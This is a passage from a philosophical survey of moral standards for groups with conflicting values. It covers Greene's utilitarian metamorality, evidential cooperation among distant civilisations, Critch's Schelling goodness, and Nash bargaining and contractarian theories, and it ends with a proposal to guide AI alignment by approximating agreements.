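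Greene can give up the talk of ideals and keep his practical proposal, because a standard for settling disputes between groups does not have to be an ideal for private life. He already accepts that asking people to abandon their families for strangers would be a disaster, and so would not maximise happiness.

### Can Greene do without moral truth?

Greene also argues against the intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even if his body would stop it and save five others. In one sample Greene described, about 30 per cent approved of pushing him, but about twice as many approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene thinks the difference between pushing him and using a switch is morally irrelevant, so the intuition should not be enough to rule out a global standard.

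Kraaijeveld and Sauer find this inconsistent with the rest of his case. An intuition can fail to track moral truth only if there is a moral truth to track, yet Greene relies on there being none that people can reach. They argue that he cannot give up that claim, because people who could discover the moral truth would follow it and would not need a standard made from shared values. They compare this to science, where nobody needs a "metascience" to reconcile rival groups as long as scientists can find out what is true. Greene might instead call the intuitions undesirable because they lead to less happiness, but then he would be assuming the standard he wants to defend.

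A better reply would be that people can find fault with an intuition by their own standards. Someone who learns that her verdict changed because of a switch may decide that it shouldn't have, just as a juror may reject his own verdict on learning that the defendant's race influenced it. Neither needs a theory of moral truth to do this. But the reply works only when people don't accept what caused their intuition as a good reason for it. It gives the opponent of abortion no reason to change her mind if she still thinks, after reflection, that the right to life is what matters.

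Kraaijeveld and Sauer reject the simpler charge that without moral truth nobody has a reason to end the conflict. People can want peace because conflict hurts them. They conclude that Greene should keep denying that moral truth is accessible but drop his argument from unreliable intuitions. He can then still appeal to a shared concern for happiness, but the many anti-utilitarian intuitions people also share become rival candidates for common ground.

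### Judging other groups from within one's own

Another criticism is that Greene presents himself as neutral but judges other groups by the standards of his own. His treatment of abortion partly supports this criticism. In the Harvard University article, he says that the case against abortion rests on the belief that an embryo has a soul, and that there is no evidence for this. Many opponents of abortion would not accept that description, and those who do believe in the soul may not agree that a public standard should exclude such beliefs.

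In his defence, he questions the other side too. He asks what has changed if a woman has a right to choose early in pregnancy but not at nine months. If the answer is that the fetus can feel pain or is conscious, the same seems to be true of many animals that people eat.

Greene also has evidence that the standard can lead people away from the views of their own group. Around 1785, when English law punished gay sex with death, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of homosexuality. According to Greene, Bentham shared the feelings of his contemporaries but could find no harm that justified the law. This shows that a utilitarian can reject the views he was brought up with. It is weaker evidence that the standard is neutral, because Greene's audience already agreed with Bentham. A harder test would be whether the standard could persuade that audience of something it still found repugnant.

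### Happiness for institutions, intuition for conduct

Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, grants Greene's standard for the sake of argument and asks where people should apply it. Suppose a passenger leaves a taxi without paying. Chasing him or going to the police will probably cost the driver more than the fare, and one driver's decision will hardly affect what other passengers expect. A driver who wants to do the most good will therefore let him go and spend the time on something more useful. But if all drivers reason this way, passengers will learn that they can ride for free. Drivers prevent this when they are angry enough to punish cheats even if it costs them more than the fare.

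Greene agrees that feelings such as anger are useful, but Freiman argues that people must also think them correct. A driver who sees her anger as merely a useful illusion will set it aside when punishment is no longer useful, and passengers who know this have less to fear.

Shared intuitions also help people predict one another, and a better rule may not be able to replace them. Freiman compares English with Esperanto, a language designed to be easy. Suppose that when two people meet, each gets 8 if both speak English, 10 if both speak Esperanto, and nothing if their languages differ. If a fraction p of the people someone meets speak Esperanto, she expects 10p from speaking Esperanto and 8(1 − p) from speaking English, so she gains by switching to Esperanto only if p is above 4/9. When almost everyone speaks English, nobody has a reason to switch alone, although everyone would be better off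 if they all switched together. An attractive standard can likewise fail as a focal point if too few people already use it.

Freiman proposes keeping ordinary moral rules for personal conduct and using happiness as the measure for public policy. Intuitions about questions such as abortion and euthanasia conflict, so they provide no settled point of agreement. He notes that Rawls also separates the principles for institutions from those for individuals.

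This means people would have to give up much less, but it may make the remaining conflicts harder to settle. Freiman wants people to regard their personal morality as correct rather than merely useful. A voter who is certain that abortion is murder would have to set that belief aside when deciding what the law should allow, and the firmer the belief, the less likely she is to do so. Happiness may also have to compete with other standards in public policy, since many constitutions already protect rights.

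### Greene's later statements

Greene has not abandoned the proposal. Kraaijeveld and Sauer report that Greene considered in a 2017 paper whether people could instead learn better intuitions from experience, but answered that this might only reinforce the differences between tribes. In Giving What We Can's *Podcast interview #4* (2021), he again asked what kind of morality people with competing values need in order to share one planet.

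In an undated interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Morality Scaled Up with Joshua Greene*, Greene describes utilitarianism as a benchmark for outcomes and leaves open how people should reach them, so fostering empathy for strangers might work better than calculation. This is compatible with much of Freiman's argument. When the interviewer asked who gets to decide on a metamorality, Greene said he hoped for a gradual consensus like the one against slavery, but was "not very optimistic about this in the short term". Groups bargaining now therefore cannot rely on such a consensus.

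Greene's recent work includes a more modest approach to conflict between groups. His *Publications* lists a 2025 research briefing in *Nature Human Behaviour* on using a cooperative online quiz game to reduce political animosity in the United States. Political opponents can play the game without first agreeing on a common measure of value.

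## Cooperation between agents who cannot communicate

Greene's groups can talk to one another, but a large enough universe probably contains civilisations so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Some of their members may care about what happens in regions they will never see. For example, someone who values art may want more of it wherever it can exist. Such agents could gain by serving one another's values, but they could never negotiate or check whether anyone had kept a promise. Each would have to work out alone what the others will do, like Schelling's two people in New York, but without their shared knowledge of the city.

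### Treating one's own choice as evidence

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described how people might cooperate without any contact. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts his example. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C or D without consulting the others. Each reply of C earns the other 19 people $2 each, and each reply of D earns the person who sent it $5. Each person cares only about her own money.

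Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D. The organiser also tells the players in the letter that they were chosen because all 20 think alike about such puzzles. A player who decides on C therefore has evidence that the others will too, since they are reasoning in the same way. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

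Sending C can be the better choice even if the players don't think exactly alike. Suppose each of the others sends C with probability p if one player sends C, and with probability q if she sends D. She expects $38p from sending C and $5 + $38q from sending D, so C is better if p exceeds q by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Under standard game theory, she should send D because her letter has no effect on anyone else's. Oesterheld replies with a version in which the other 19 are exact copies of her in identical surroundings. She still can't influence them, but she can hardly expect them to send C while she sends D. Under evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence in this way, so she should send C. Someone who thinks only the effects of a choice matter will reject this step, and therefore most of the case for cooperating with distant agents.

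Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. He applies it to distant civilisations instead. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who also value things such as art and science. Far away, an art lover lives in a world full of art but also of suffering that she could relieve with little sacrifice. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

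An agent may have reason to help others who cannot help it in return, because its choice is also evidence about whether a third group will help it. The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

### A shared sum

The players in the letter game have only one way to cooperate, but distant agents may have many, and these will benefit some agents more than others. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper on choices made by identical agents, notes that identical agents will reach the same decision, but agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains. This turns the decision into a negotiation, which distant agents cannot hold.

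Oesterheld argues that agents who cannot communicate would gain most if they all maximised the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Each would take whichever of its available actions added most to this sum. This is the perfectly altruistic procedure, provided the weights count everyone's interests equally.

Suppose Ann and Ben live in different regions of such a universe. Ann values only art and Ben only happiness, wherever they occur. Ann's region can make 10 units of art or 12 of happiness, and Ben's can make 12 of art or 10 of happiness. Each gets 10 units of what they value if both serve their own values, and 12 if both serve the other's.

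Suppose Ann and Ben both count a unit of art as worth w units of happiness. Ann's region then makes happiness if 12 is greater than 10w, which means w is below 1.2. Ben's region makes art if 12w is greater than 10, which means w is above about 0.83. If w is between these limits, Ann and Ben each get 12 units of what they value. If w is outside them, both regions make the same good, so one of the two gets everything.

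| Weight on art (w) | Ann's region makes | Ben's region makes | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared sum | 10 art | 10 happiness | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 happiness | 10 happiness | 0 | 22 |
| 1 | 12 happiness | 12 art | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 10 art | 12 art | 22 | 0 |

If Ann uses a weight of 1.5 while Ben uses 1, she still gets 22 and he still gets nothing, so she seems to gain by favouring art. But if they reason alike, her bias towards art is evidence that Ben has a similar bias towards happiness. If he counts a unit of happiness as worth 1.5 units of art, they each use their own region for their own values and get 10 again. Superrationality therefore gives Ann a reason to choose a balanced weight, as long as she and Ben have the same idea of what balance is.

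### Why the weights must match

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, assumes that each agent's contribution to everyone's utility doesn't depend on what the others do, and that each agent can trade one value for another along a smooth curve. He proves that, under these assumptions, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, but not if any two of them use different weights.

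The reason is easiest to see if returns diminish. Suppose each region can make any mixture of a units of art and h units of happiness for which a² + h² = 100. Ann values a unit of art twice as much as a unit of happiness, and Ben does the reverse. If each maximizes their own values, Ann's region makes 8.94 units of art and 4.47 of happiness, and Ben's makes 4.47 of art and 8.94 of happiness. Together the two regions make 13.42 units of each.

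Ann could give up 0.1 units of art in her region to make nearly 0.2 more units of happiness. Ben could give up 0.1 units of happiness in his to make nearly 0.2 more units of art. If both did so, each would gain almost 0.1. They can keep making such improvements until art trades for happiness at the same rate in both regions. Since each agent's weights determine the rate in its region, this happens only when the weights match. With equal weights on art and happiness, Ann and Ben each get 14.14.

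In the simpler example, Ann could use a weight of 0.9 and Ben 1.1 without losing anything, because each region would still make the same things. Treutlein allows for this leeway where the frontier has a corner.

Matching weights prevent waste, but they don't guarantee that both parties gain. If Ann and Ben both count art double when returns diminish, Ann gets 17.89 and Ben gets 8.94. No other outcome is better for both, but Ben would have got 10 if each had served their own value. He gains from using the shared weights only if art's weight is below about 1.73 times that of his own value.

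### Fixing the weights or picking the outcome

Oesterheld wants weights that give every cooperator the same gains from compromise, though he acknowledges that comparing utilities between agents is difficult. These weights can be very unequal. In the three-plan example, the equal-gains lottery has the greatest weighted sum only if Ben's points count six times as much as Ann's. In that case, the equal-gains rule determines the outcome, and maximizing the weighted sum is only a way to implement it.

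Agents could instead fix the weights without considering who gains, by normalising their utility functions. Oesterheld suggests giving all of them the same variance, a measure of how spread out the options' utilities are. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than without cooperation. In his example, two players each get 0 if they act selfishly. The first can give up 1 to give the second 3, but the second can't help him in return, since his only other action would hurt them both. Their utility functions already have the same variance, so the first player must make the sacrifice to maximise the normalised sum.

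The first player does better by refusing to take part, and Treutlein concludes that a compromise must leave every party better off by its own values. He suspects that any method that fixes the weights first can violate this condition.

Treutlein would rather use the Nash rule to pick the outcome, after which the agents can work out weights that lead to it. Distant agents can expect one another to use a rule only if it is simple and others are likely to discover it. The Nash rule follows from a few plausible conditions, and economists on Earth have already found it, which is some evidence that others would too. He says that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility and that no theorem supports it. In the art-and-happiness example, the Nash rule gives Ann and Ben 12 each, the same outcome as a balanced sum.

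Treutlein studies a kind of equilibrium in which each agent treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices and does as well as it can on that evidence. Extending a result by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, he proves that any outcome can be such an equilibrium if every agent prefers it to what they would get if each served only itself. These outcomes include the Nash outcome, the outcome with the greatest total (whenever everyone gains from it), and many others, so the agents need a focal point to select one.

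Maximizing total utility has the advantage over the Nash rule, as a focal point, that it needs no disagreement point. The Nash rule measures gains from such a point, and agents who never bargain have no obvious one. It could be the outcome if each agent serves only itself or if each acts to strengthen its bargaining position, and Treutlein leaves the choice open. He also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the Nash compromise and cooperating among themselves. But maximizing the total requires a common scale of utility, which the Nash rule does not, and agents who cannot communicate may also lack such a scale.

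### When some values are more common

The choice between the two rules matters more when one value has more supporters. In Treutlein's model, an agent's gain from a compromise depends on how many agents it expects to help it, and its loss depends on how many it expects to share its values, since they will all make the same sacrifice.

Suppose there are many regions like Ann's and Ben's, with the original choice of 10 or 12 units, and 70 per cent belong to agents like Ann. If all agents serve themselves, the average region produces 7 units of art and 3 of happiness. A perfect altruist who counts every agent equally must weight art by 0.7 and happiness by 0.3, to match the share of agents who care about each. A unit of art is then worth about 2.33 units of happiness, which is above the limit of 1.2, so altruists make art in every region.

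| Rule | Art per region | Happiness per region |
|---|---|---|
| All serve themselves | 7 | 3 |
| Greatest total, counting each agent equally | 10.6 | 0 |
| Nash rule | 7.77 | 3.40 |

Under the Nash rule, about 40 per cent of the regions like Ann's switch to making happiness, all the regions like Ben's make art, and everyone gains. Under the total rule, agents like Ben lose even the happiness they would have made for themselves. If Ben thinks his choice is evidence about what others do, he has a strong reason not to choose the total rule. Both sides gain from the total rule only if Ann's side has between about 45 and 55 per cent of the regions.

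Ben's answer might change if he chose a policy as though he did not yet know his values. Oesterheld favours "updateless" reasoning, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. With a 70 per cent chance of valuing art, such an agent would expect 7.42 from the total rule, 6.46 from the Nash rule and 5.8 from everyone serving themselves. It would therefore choose the total rule, like Harsanyi's observer behind the veil of ignorance.

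Treutlein replies that even an updateless agent starts with some beliefs and will cooperate only if it expects to gain given those beliefs. If Ben's starting point already includes his concern for happiness, he still refuses. The argument for the greatest total therefore depends on how much agents set aside before they choose, and distant agents would have to expect one another to set aside the same things.

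### Schelling goodness

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes another way for agents with no shared history to find common ground. He starts with a multiple-choice question Q and a population P, then defines a new question, S(P, Q): what answer to Q would be most common in P if all its members answered separately while trying to give the most common answer, and all knew that the others were trying to do the same?

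The answer to S(P, Q) can differ from what most people believe. Critch recalls communities where people would have confidently predicted that others would call premarital sex "bad", although most people there were having it. People can recognise such an answer without endorsing it or living by it.

Critch shows how such answers form by moving Schelling's meeting puzzle to Paris, where most people would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten randomly chosen people join the game, Critch expects each player to become more confident about which answer will be most common, because large groups are easier to predict than individuals. If players must give something up to guess, this confidence leads more of them to take part, which makes the answer safer still and draws in others. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect, and it starts only if one answer is already clearly ahead.

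One commenter, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. They also gave the puzzle to Google's Gemini model, which chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and Notre-Dame when asked in French. Critch agrees that the answer depends on the population and says that much of moral reasoning is balancing the answers of the different populations one belongs to.

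He is most interested in a population of all kinds of successful civilisations. They share no landmarks, so he looks for verdicts with short arguments that any of them could find. His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent capable of coordination, without its permission, in a way that disrupts expectations about who controls what. Any lasting group needs some of its plans and resources to be secure, whether its members are individuals or civilisations. A civilisation that openly regarded stealing as good would have to devote a lot of resources to guarding everything. This is easy to see, so each civilisation can expect the others to see it too, which makes "bad" the focal verdict on stealing.

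Critch reaches similar verdicts against lying, killing and one civilisation destroying another, and in favour of honesty, healing and mutually beneficial trade. He also thinks the population would approve of humans and AI systems treating each other with respect, and would disapprove of permanently excluding either from cooperation. These verdicts hold only other things being equal, so a plan that involves lying may still be worth carrying out, even though the lying counts against it.

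### From simple norms to the greatest total

A verdict that something counts for or against a plan doesn't specify how much it counts, while adding up considerations requires exact weights. If Ann and Ben both accept that mutually beneficial trade is good, they have a reason to move from 10 each to 12 each. But with diminishing returns, they could get 14.14 each with equal weights, or 16.64 for Ann and 11.09 for Ben if both use a weight of 1.5 on art. Ann and Ben each do better under either outcome than with 10 each, so the norm in favour of trade doesn't determine which one they should aim for.

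The method could also apply to impartial maximising itself, by asking whether a diverse population would call it good or bad to choose the greatest total, counting everyone equally. The short argument for "good" is that the rule wastes nothing, and the short argument for "bad" is that it can leave a minority with less than it could have made alone. Critch does not discuss this question, but some of his verdicts favour a bargain. He thinks the population would prefer bargaining and consent over unilateral seizure, and would leave civilisations some freedom to pursue their own ideas of what is good. A milder norm, that other agents' interests should count for something, is more likely to be a focal answer, but it is much weaker than perfect altruism.

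Critch points out that a question with two possible answers almost never produces an exact tie, so one answer will be more common even if nobody is sure which. Agents may still be unable to find it. In one of his examples, 10 per cent of a population would answer "good" and 20 per cent "bad" for simple reasons, while the other 70 per cent would answer "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who couldn't follow the hard reason might wrongly guess that "bad" was the focal answer. Calculating the greatest total across distant civilisations would involve many reasons that are similarly hard to follow.

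Agents would also need to agree on which population they are trying to match. Critch suggests starting with one's own estimate of what minds exist, averaging the estimates that those minds would make, and repeating the process. A commenter worried that minds that think only they exist might dominate the result. Critch answered that civilisations grow better when their members recognise the value of others. That may rule out the extreme case, but it doesn't show that agents with different starting estimates would arrive at the same population, as the total rule requires. If Ann believes that 70 per cent of the regions belong to agents like her and Ben believes that half do, they will use different weights even if both are perfect altruists.

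Critch's earlier idea of "acausal normalcy" came closer to a common sum. He argued that a civilisation should work out what the whole population of civilisations values and produce that, since many of them might then reward it at once, rather than fixate on trading with one distant partner it has imagined. But he gave no weights for combining their values. He thought shared norms mattered more than trades, and his main candidates were norms of respecting boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before entering its territory. These norms would forbid Ben's region from invading Ann's but would not determine how much art Ben's region should make.

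### Objections to Schelling goodness

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and ethics, questioned whether even the verdict on stealing is universal. He stops his AI coding agents and takes back their resources all the time, and he imagined a civilisation of countless agents all serving one superintelligence. Its members might find it wasteful to ask permission before taking something, or might never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch first asked whether these were separate agents at all, since taking something from a part of oneself isn't usually stealing.

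Wei Dai then said that norms may depend heavily on context, and that other civilisations may not be trying to agree about the questions that interest humans. Critch replied that his definition only supposes that they are trying, and does not claim that they are. This answers the charge that he has made a false assumption, but it also makes the idea less useful for bargaining. Ann and Ben each need to know what the other will actually do. They can predict this from the answer both would give in a hypothetical guessing game only if each has some reason to act on that answer.

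Another commenter thought Critch's question treats two different acts as one. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that stealing from its own members is bad, and still expect others to agree that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replied that stealing between groups is stealing within the larger group that includes them all, and harms it in the same way. He conceded that if the question were which is better, the population might choose stealing from outsiders. So the wording of a question can affect which answer is focal, and agents who cannot communicate cannot agree on the wording.

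The argument from survival also seems weaker for civilisations that can never meet. One commenter asked why successful civilisations would object to stealing from those they have no causal contact with. Critch said he expects the distinction between causal and other connections to lose its moral importance. The commenter then asked whether civilisations that think this way are any more likely to survive and grow. A norm of fair dealing helps neighbours prosper together, but a civilisation that helps a region it can never reach gets nothing in return that helps it survive. Distant agents might extend the norms they learned among neighbours, or accept the superrational argument, but natural selection alone would do little to favour this.

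Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, asked why he should act on these verdicts. He thought that if a diverse population had to say whether people should follow their own morality or the population's verdicts, the focal answer would be "their own". Critch agreed that people should act on everything they care about, and asked only that the shared verdicts be given some weight. One reason to do so is that an agent who follows them is easier to recognise as a trustworthy partner. That is enough to give an agent some concern for others, but following the shared sum would mean giving its own values no special weight.

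Another objection was that the population might approve of exploiting beings who have no power to resist. Critch suspected the opposite, because any being might lose its power and would then want some protection. He was less confident of this than of the verdict on stealing. His reason resembles the argument for the veil of ignorance and has the same weakness in a bargain, because it persuades only those who think they might really end up without power.

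## The case for a bargain over an altruistic total

Harsanyi's observer would choose P, but the real Ben has nothing to gain from it. Supporters of bargaining start from this fact and argue that when people want different things and nobody can force them to agree, each needs a reason to accept the terms based on his actual values.

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, gives an example in which maximizing the total and bargaining lead to very different results. Two people have 10 tokens to divide, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is greatest, at $20, if the second person takes all the tokens, but the first would be unlikely to agree to that. The Nash rule gives them five tokens each, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. This lowers the total to $15, but both people gain.

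People can refuse for unselfish reasons, though an altruist might call the first person's refusal selfish. If Ann wants the money for a museum and Ben wants it for a hospital, Ben has as much reason to reject a plan that gives the hospital nothing as he would if the money were for himself.

### Nash's axioms

Theorists usually list four conditions behind Nash's product of gains:

- The parties don't settle for an agreement if another would be better for both.
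- If swapping the parties' names would leave the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
- The choice doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures utility.
- If the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

Nash defended the condition about swapped names, called symmetry, by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled. He defended the last condition by arguing that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains. Once they have promised, they face the smaller set of options and have no reason to change their minds.

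His proof applies directly to the three plans. If we measure Ann's utility in units of 6 points and Ben's in units of 3, Q is worth 1 to each of them, P is worth 1.67 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and R is worth nothing to Ann and 1.33 to Ben. No plan has a total above 2, so no lottery over the plans has an expected total above 2.

Suppose Ann and Ben could instead divide up to 2 units between them in any way they like. Their positions are interchangeable, so they gain equally, and since they waste nothing, they get 1 each, which is what Q gives them. This larger problem contains all their original options, so by the last condition they still choose Q when only those options remain. If Ben's utilities had been 100 times as large, the proof would have begun by dividing them by 300 instead of 3, and the rest would be the same.

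At the Nash agreement, no change raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it cuts the other's. Moving from Q to P raises Ann's gain by 67 per cent but cuts Ben's by 100 per cent, and moving from Q to R raises Ben's gain by 33 per cent but cuts Ann's by 100 per cent. These percentages are the same in any units.

Apart from ties, the total rule meets all of these conditions except independence of units. The altruist can object that this condition excludes important information, such as whether a token does the second person twice as much good. A supporter of bargaining can answer that the parties may have no agreed way to establish such a fact, and that even if they did, the first person would have no self-interested reason to give up all the tokens.

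The two rules are also closely related. In the rescaled units, Q has the greatest total as well as the greatest product, so the Nash rule picks the same plan as a weighted sum that counts each of Ben's points twice as much as Ann's. Harsanyi's premises left this relative weight open, and the bargain determines it. But the weight changes with the available options, which is why the Nash rule can give different results before and after a coin toss.

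The condition about smaller sets is the most controversial. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different list of four axioms leads to a rule that makes gains proportional to each party's best hope. Suppose a new law caps the chance of P in any lottery at 3/23. The law still allows Ann and Ben's original Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, which uses exactly that chance. But Ann's best hope has fallen from 10 to about 6.52, so the rule now gives her about 5.13 and Ben about 3.15. On Nash's view, the law should change nothing, because it removes only options that they would not have chosen. On the Kalai–Smorodinsky view, Ann has a weaker claim because she has less to give up.

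Mariotti derives the Nash rule without the disputed condition in *Fair Bargains*. He instead uses a weak principle of justice, under which an agreement fails if another would be better for everyone, either as it stands or with the names swapped. P passes this test in the original units. But if we multiply Ben's points by four, Q is worth 6 to Ann and 12 to Ben. Swapping the names gives 12 and 6, which is better for both than P's 10 and 0, so P fails. Only the Nash agreement passes in every choice of units.

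Roth found that Nash's efficiency condition can also be replaced, by a requirement that both parties gain from the agreement. The product rule follows from this requirement and the other three conditions. P fails the requirement because Ben gains nothing.

These axioms don't describe how people would reach the agreement. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, describe a process by which they could. The parties take turns making offers, and in one version each refusal carries a risk that the talks will break down. Each party offers the other just enough that the other would gain nothing by refusing.

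If the risk is 10 per cent, Ann proposes terms worth 6.34 to her and 2.74 to Ben, while Ben would propose terms worth 5.71 to her and 3.05 to himself. Ben accepts 2.74 because a 90 per cent chance of 3.05 is worth the same to him. If the risk is only 1 per cent, Ann proposes 6.03 and 2.97, and Ben would propose 5.97 and 3.00. As the risk approaches zero, the advantage of making the first offer disappears and the terms approach Q.

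### Bargaining over the rule

Ann and Ben can each work out what a rule would give them, so they may disagree about the rule just as they disagreed about the plan. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the game theorist van Damme studied a game in which each party names the rule it wants.

Van Damme admits only rules that are efficient, symmetric, independent of units and sensitive to risk, meaning that a party doesn't lose when the other becomes more averse to risk. This last condition reflects a result that Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe as well known: a bargainer does better when the other is more averse to risk.

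Each party demands what its own rule would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every agreement that would give either party more than it demanded, and they apply their rules again to the remaining agreements. Suppose Ann names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben names the Nash rule. Ann demands 6.52 and Ben demands 3, but no agreement gives both of them that much.

After they discard the excluded agreements, Ben's rule still picks Q because Q remains available. But Ann's rule depends on the most each party could get. Those maximums are now below 4 for Ben and 10 for Ann, so her demand falls to 6.20. In later rounds it falls to 6.08 and then 6.03, approaching the 6 that the Nash rule would have given her at the start. If both parties name the Nash rule, neither can do better by naming another. Van Damme proved that, among the admissible rules, only the Nash rule has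 this property in every bargaining problem.

This makes the Nash rule a natural stopping point for an argument about rules, at least among people who already agree to ignore units. Van Damme's conditions exclude the total rule from the start. If Ann could name the total rule, she would demand 10 in every round while Ben demanded 3, and discarding agreements would never lead them to agree.

The result also depends on the mechanism. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* discusses van Damme's mechanism alongside another by the economist Youngsub Chun. In each, only one rule is an equilibrium in every problem, but both mechanisms have undesirable properties. Parties who wanted to choose a rule this way would first have to agree on a mechanism.

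### Morality by agreement

Contractarians believe that moral principles are the terms that rational people would accept for their own benefit. David Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers first claim the most they could hope for and then make concessions. He measures each concession as a share of what the person stood to gain, so it is zero if a bargainer gets everything they claimed and 100 per cent if they get no more than they would without an agreement. The bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest percentage concession as small as possible.

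| Agreement | Ann's relative concession | Ben's relative concession |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 100% |
| Q | 40% | 25% |
| R | 100% | 0% |
| Q with chance 20/23, P with 3/23 | 35% | 35% |

With two people, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement. It gives Ben a clear complaint against P, which is that he would concede everything when they could settle on terms where neither concedes more than 35 per cent. Gauthier later gave up this principle and endorsed the Nash rule.

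A bargain also depends on its starting point. Suppose Ann has seized some of Ben's goods, so that without an agreement she would have 3 and he would have −1. Gauthier's principle would give Ann about 7.49 and Ben about 1.88, compared with 6.52 and 2.61 if both start from zero. Gauthier prevents Ann from gaining this way with a proviso adapted from John Locke. Roughly, it forbids people to make others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Ann therefore has to bargain as if she had never seized the goods.

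The proviso makes the bargain fairer, but it is less clear why a self-interested Ann would accept it. Gauthier thinks that people who want willing partners have to approach them on these terms. That gives Ann a reason only if Ben knows what she did and can do without the deal. If he needs the deal badly enough, she can keep the goods and bargain from that position.

Critics also suspect that contractarians assume impartiality when they adopt the symmetry axiom. Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, argues that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions if their question is understood correctly. Her argument describes what the parties must believe once they have agreed, but it does not explain how their beliefs come to match, so they may still need a focal point.

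Symmetry is also a weaker kind of impartiality than perfect altruism. It requires equal gains only when the parties' positions are interchangeable, and Ann's and Ben's are not.

### A principle for people who share no morality

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), the philosopher Michael Moehler limits the contractarian argument to conflicts in which people are ready to use violence and share no moral ideals or conventions that could settle the dispute. He proposes a principle for these cases. When the disputed goods allow it, people may pursue their interests only if their opponents can start from at least a minimum standard of living. Above that minimum, each side gets a share reflecting its bargaining power.

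The second part of Moehler's principle is the Nash rule. He adds the minimum because he thinks people who cannot meet their basic needs will take what they need by force. He argues that rational people who strongly prefer peace would all adopt this principle, whatever their moral views.

In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) test the argument in a formal game. Two players, Rowan and Collins, face the same conflict repeatedly and fight whenever they follow different principles. Moehler considers three principles: giving Rowan everything, giving Collins everything, and Moehler's own principle. Only the third leaves both players better off than fighting.

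But Rowan and Collins could also adopt a fixed split, such as three-eighths for Rowan and five-eighths for Collins. If both get more from this split than from fighting, and each expects the other to follow it, neither has a reason to depart from it. The same is true of infinitely many other splits. Even if Rowan would get three-quarters under the Nash rule, he does best to accept three-eighths when he expects Collins to insist on it.

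Messina and Wiens allow that bargaining power can help the parties choose among these splits by producing a focal point, if both know how strong each side is and the fact stands out enough. They also note that if people with different moral views can adopt Moehler's principle for the sake of peace, they should be able to adopt a more moral principle for the same reason, and they mention average utility as a possible rival. This leaves room for the greatest total, but only where both parties prefer it to fighting.

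The guaranteed minimum also has problems. Suppose Rowan and Collins have 100 units to divide, and fighting would leave Rowan with 50 and Collins with 10. The Nash rule gives Rowan 70 and Collins 30, which is enough for Collins if she needs 25 to live on. Moehler's principle would still raise her starting point from 10 to 25 by taking 15 from Rowan's, and the division would become 55 for Rowan and 45 for Collins. Rowan has no reason to give up the extra 15, because Collins already does better with 30 than she would by fighting.

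If Collins needs 35, the Nash rule leaves her short, and she may threaten violence. But Moehler's principle would then leave Rowan with 45, less than the 50 he expects from fighting. Messina and Wiens prove that in their model, whenever the Nash rule leaves the weaker party below the minimum, the stronger party would rather fight than accept Moehler's terms.

Moehler could reply that concessions now might leave more to divide later. Messina and Wiens answer that this is a further assumption, and that a different concession might work as well or better. A self-interested Rowan has a reason to make peace, but the minimum that makes Moehler's terms humane needs a justification other than self-interest.

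### Moral judgement as a shortcut to agreement

Levine and colleagues use bargaining to explain how people think about right and wrong, rather than to justify a moral principle. They propose a theory called resource-rational contractualism, in which many moral judgements approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could all negotiate. Since negotiating everything would take too long, people instead imagine how a negotiation would go, recall how similar cases ended, or rely on general standards such as rules against certain actions.

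In this theory, adding up people's welfare is also a shortcut to a bargain. Greene and others have argued nearly the opposite, that moral rules are easy ways to approximate the greatest welfare. Levine and colleagues reply that rational parties would choose a bargain rather than the greatest total. But a rule could be a shortcut to either one, so the existence of shortcuts does not favour either side. Cases where the two differ, like the 10 tokens, are a better test.

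Bargaining can even lead the parties to agree to maximise total welfare, as it did when Ann and Ben settled before the coin toss. This may explain why people accept impartial maximising in everyday matters, where each wins some disputes and loses others, but resist it when they know they will always lose.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They expect AI systems to make decisions that affect people and other AI agents with conflicting goals and values, and they propose that these systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would form.

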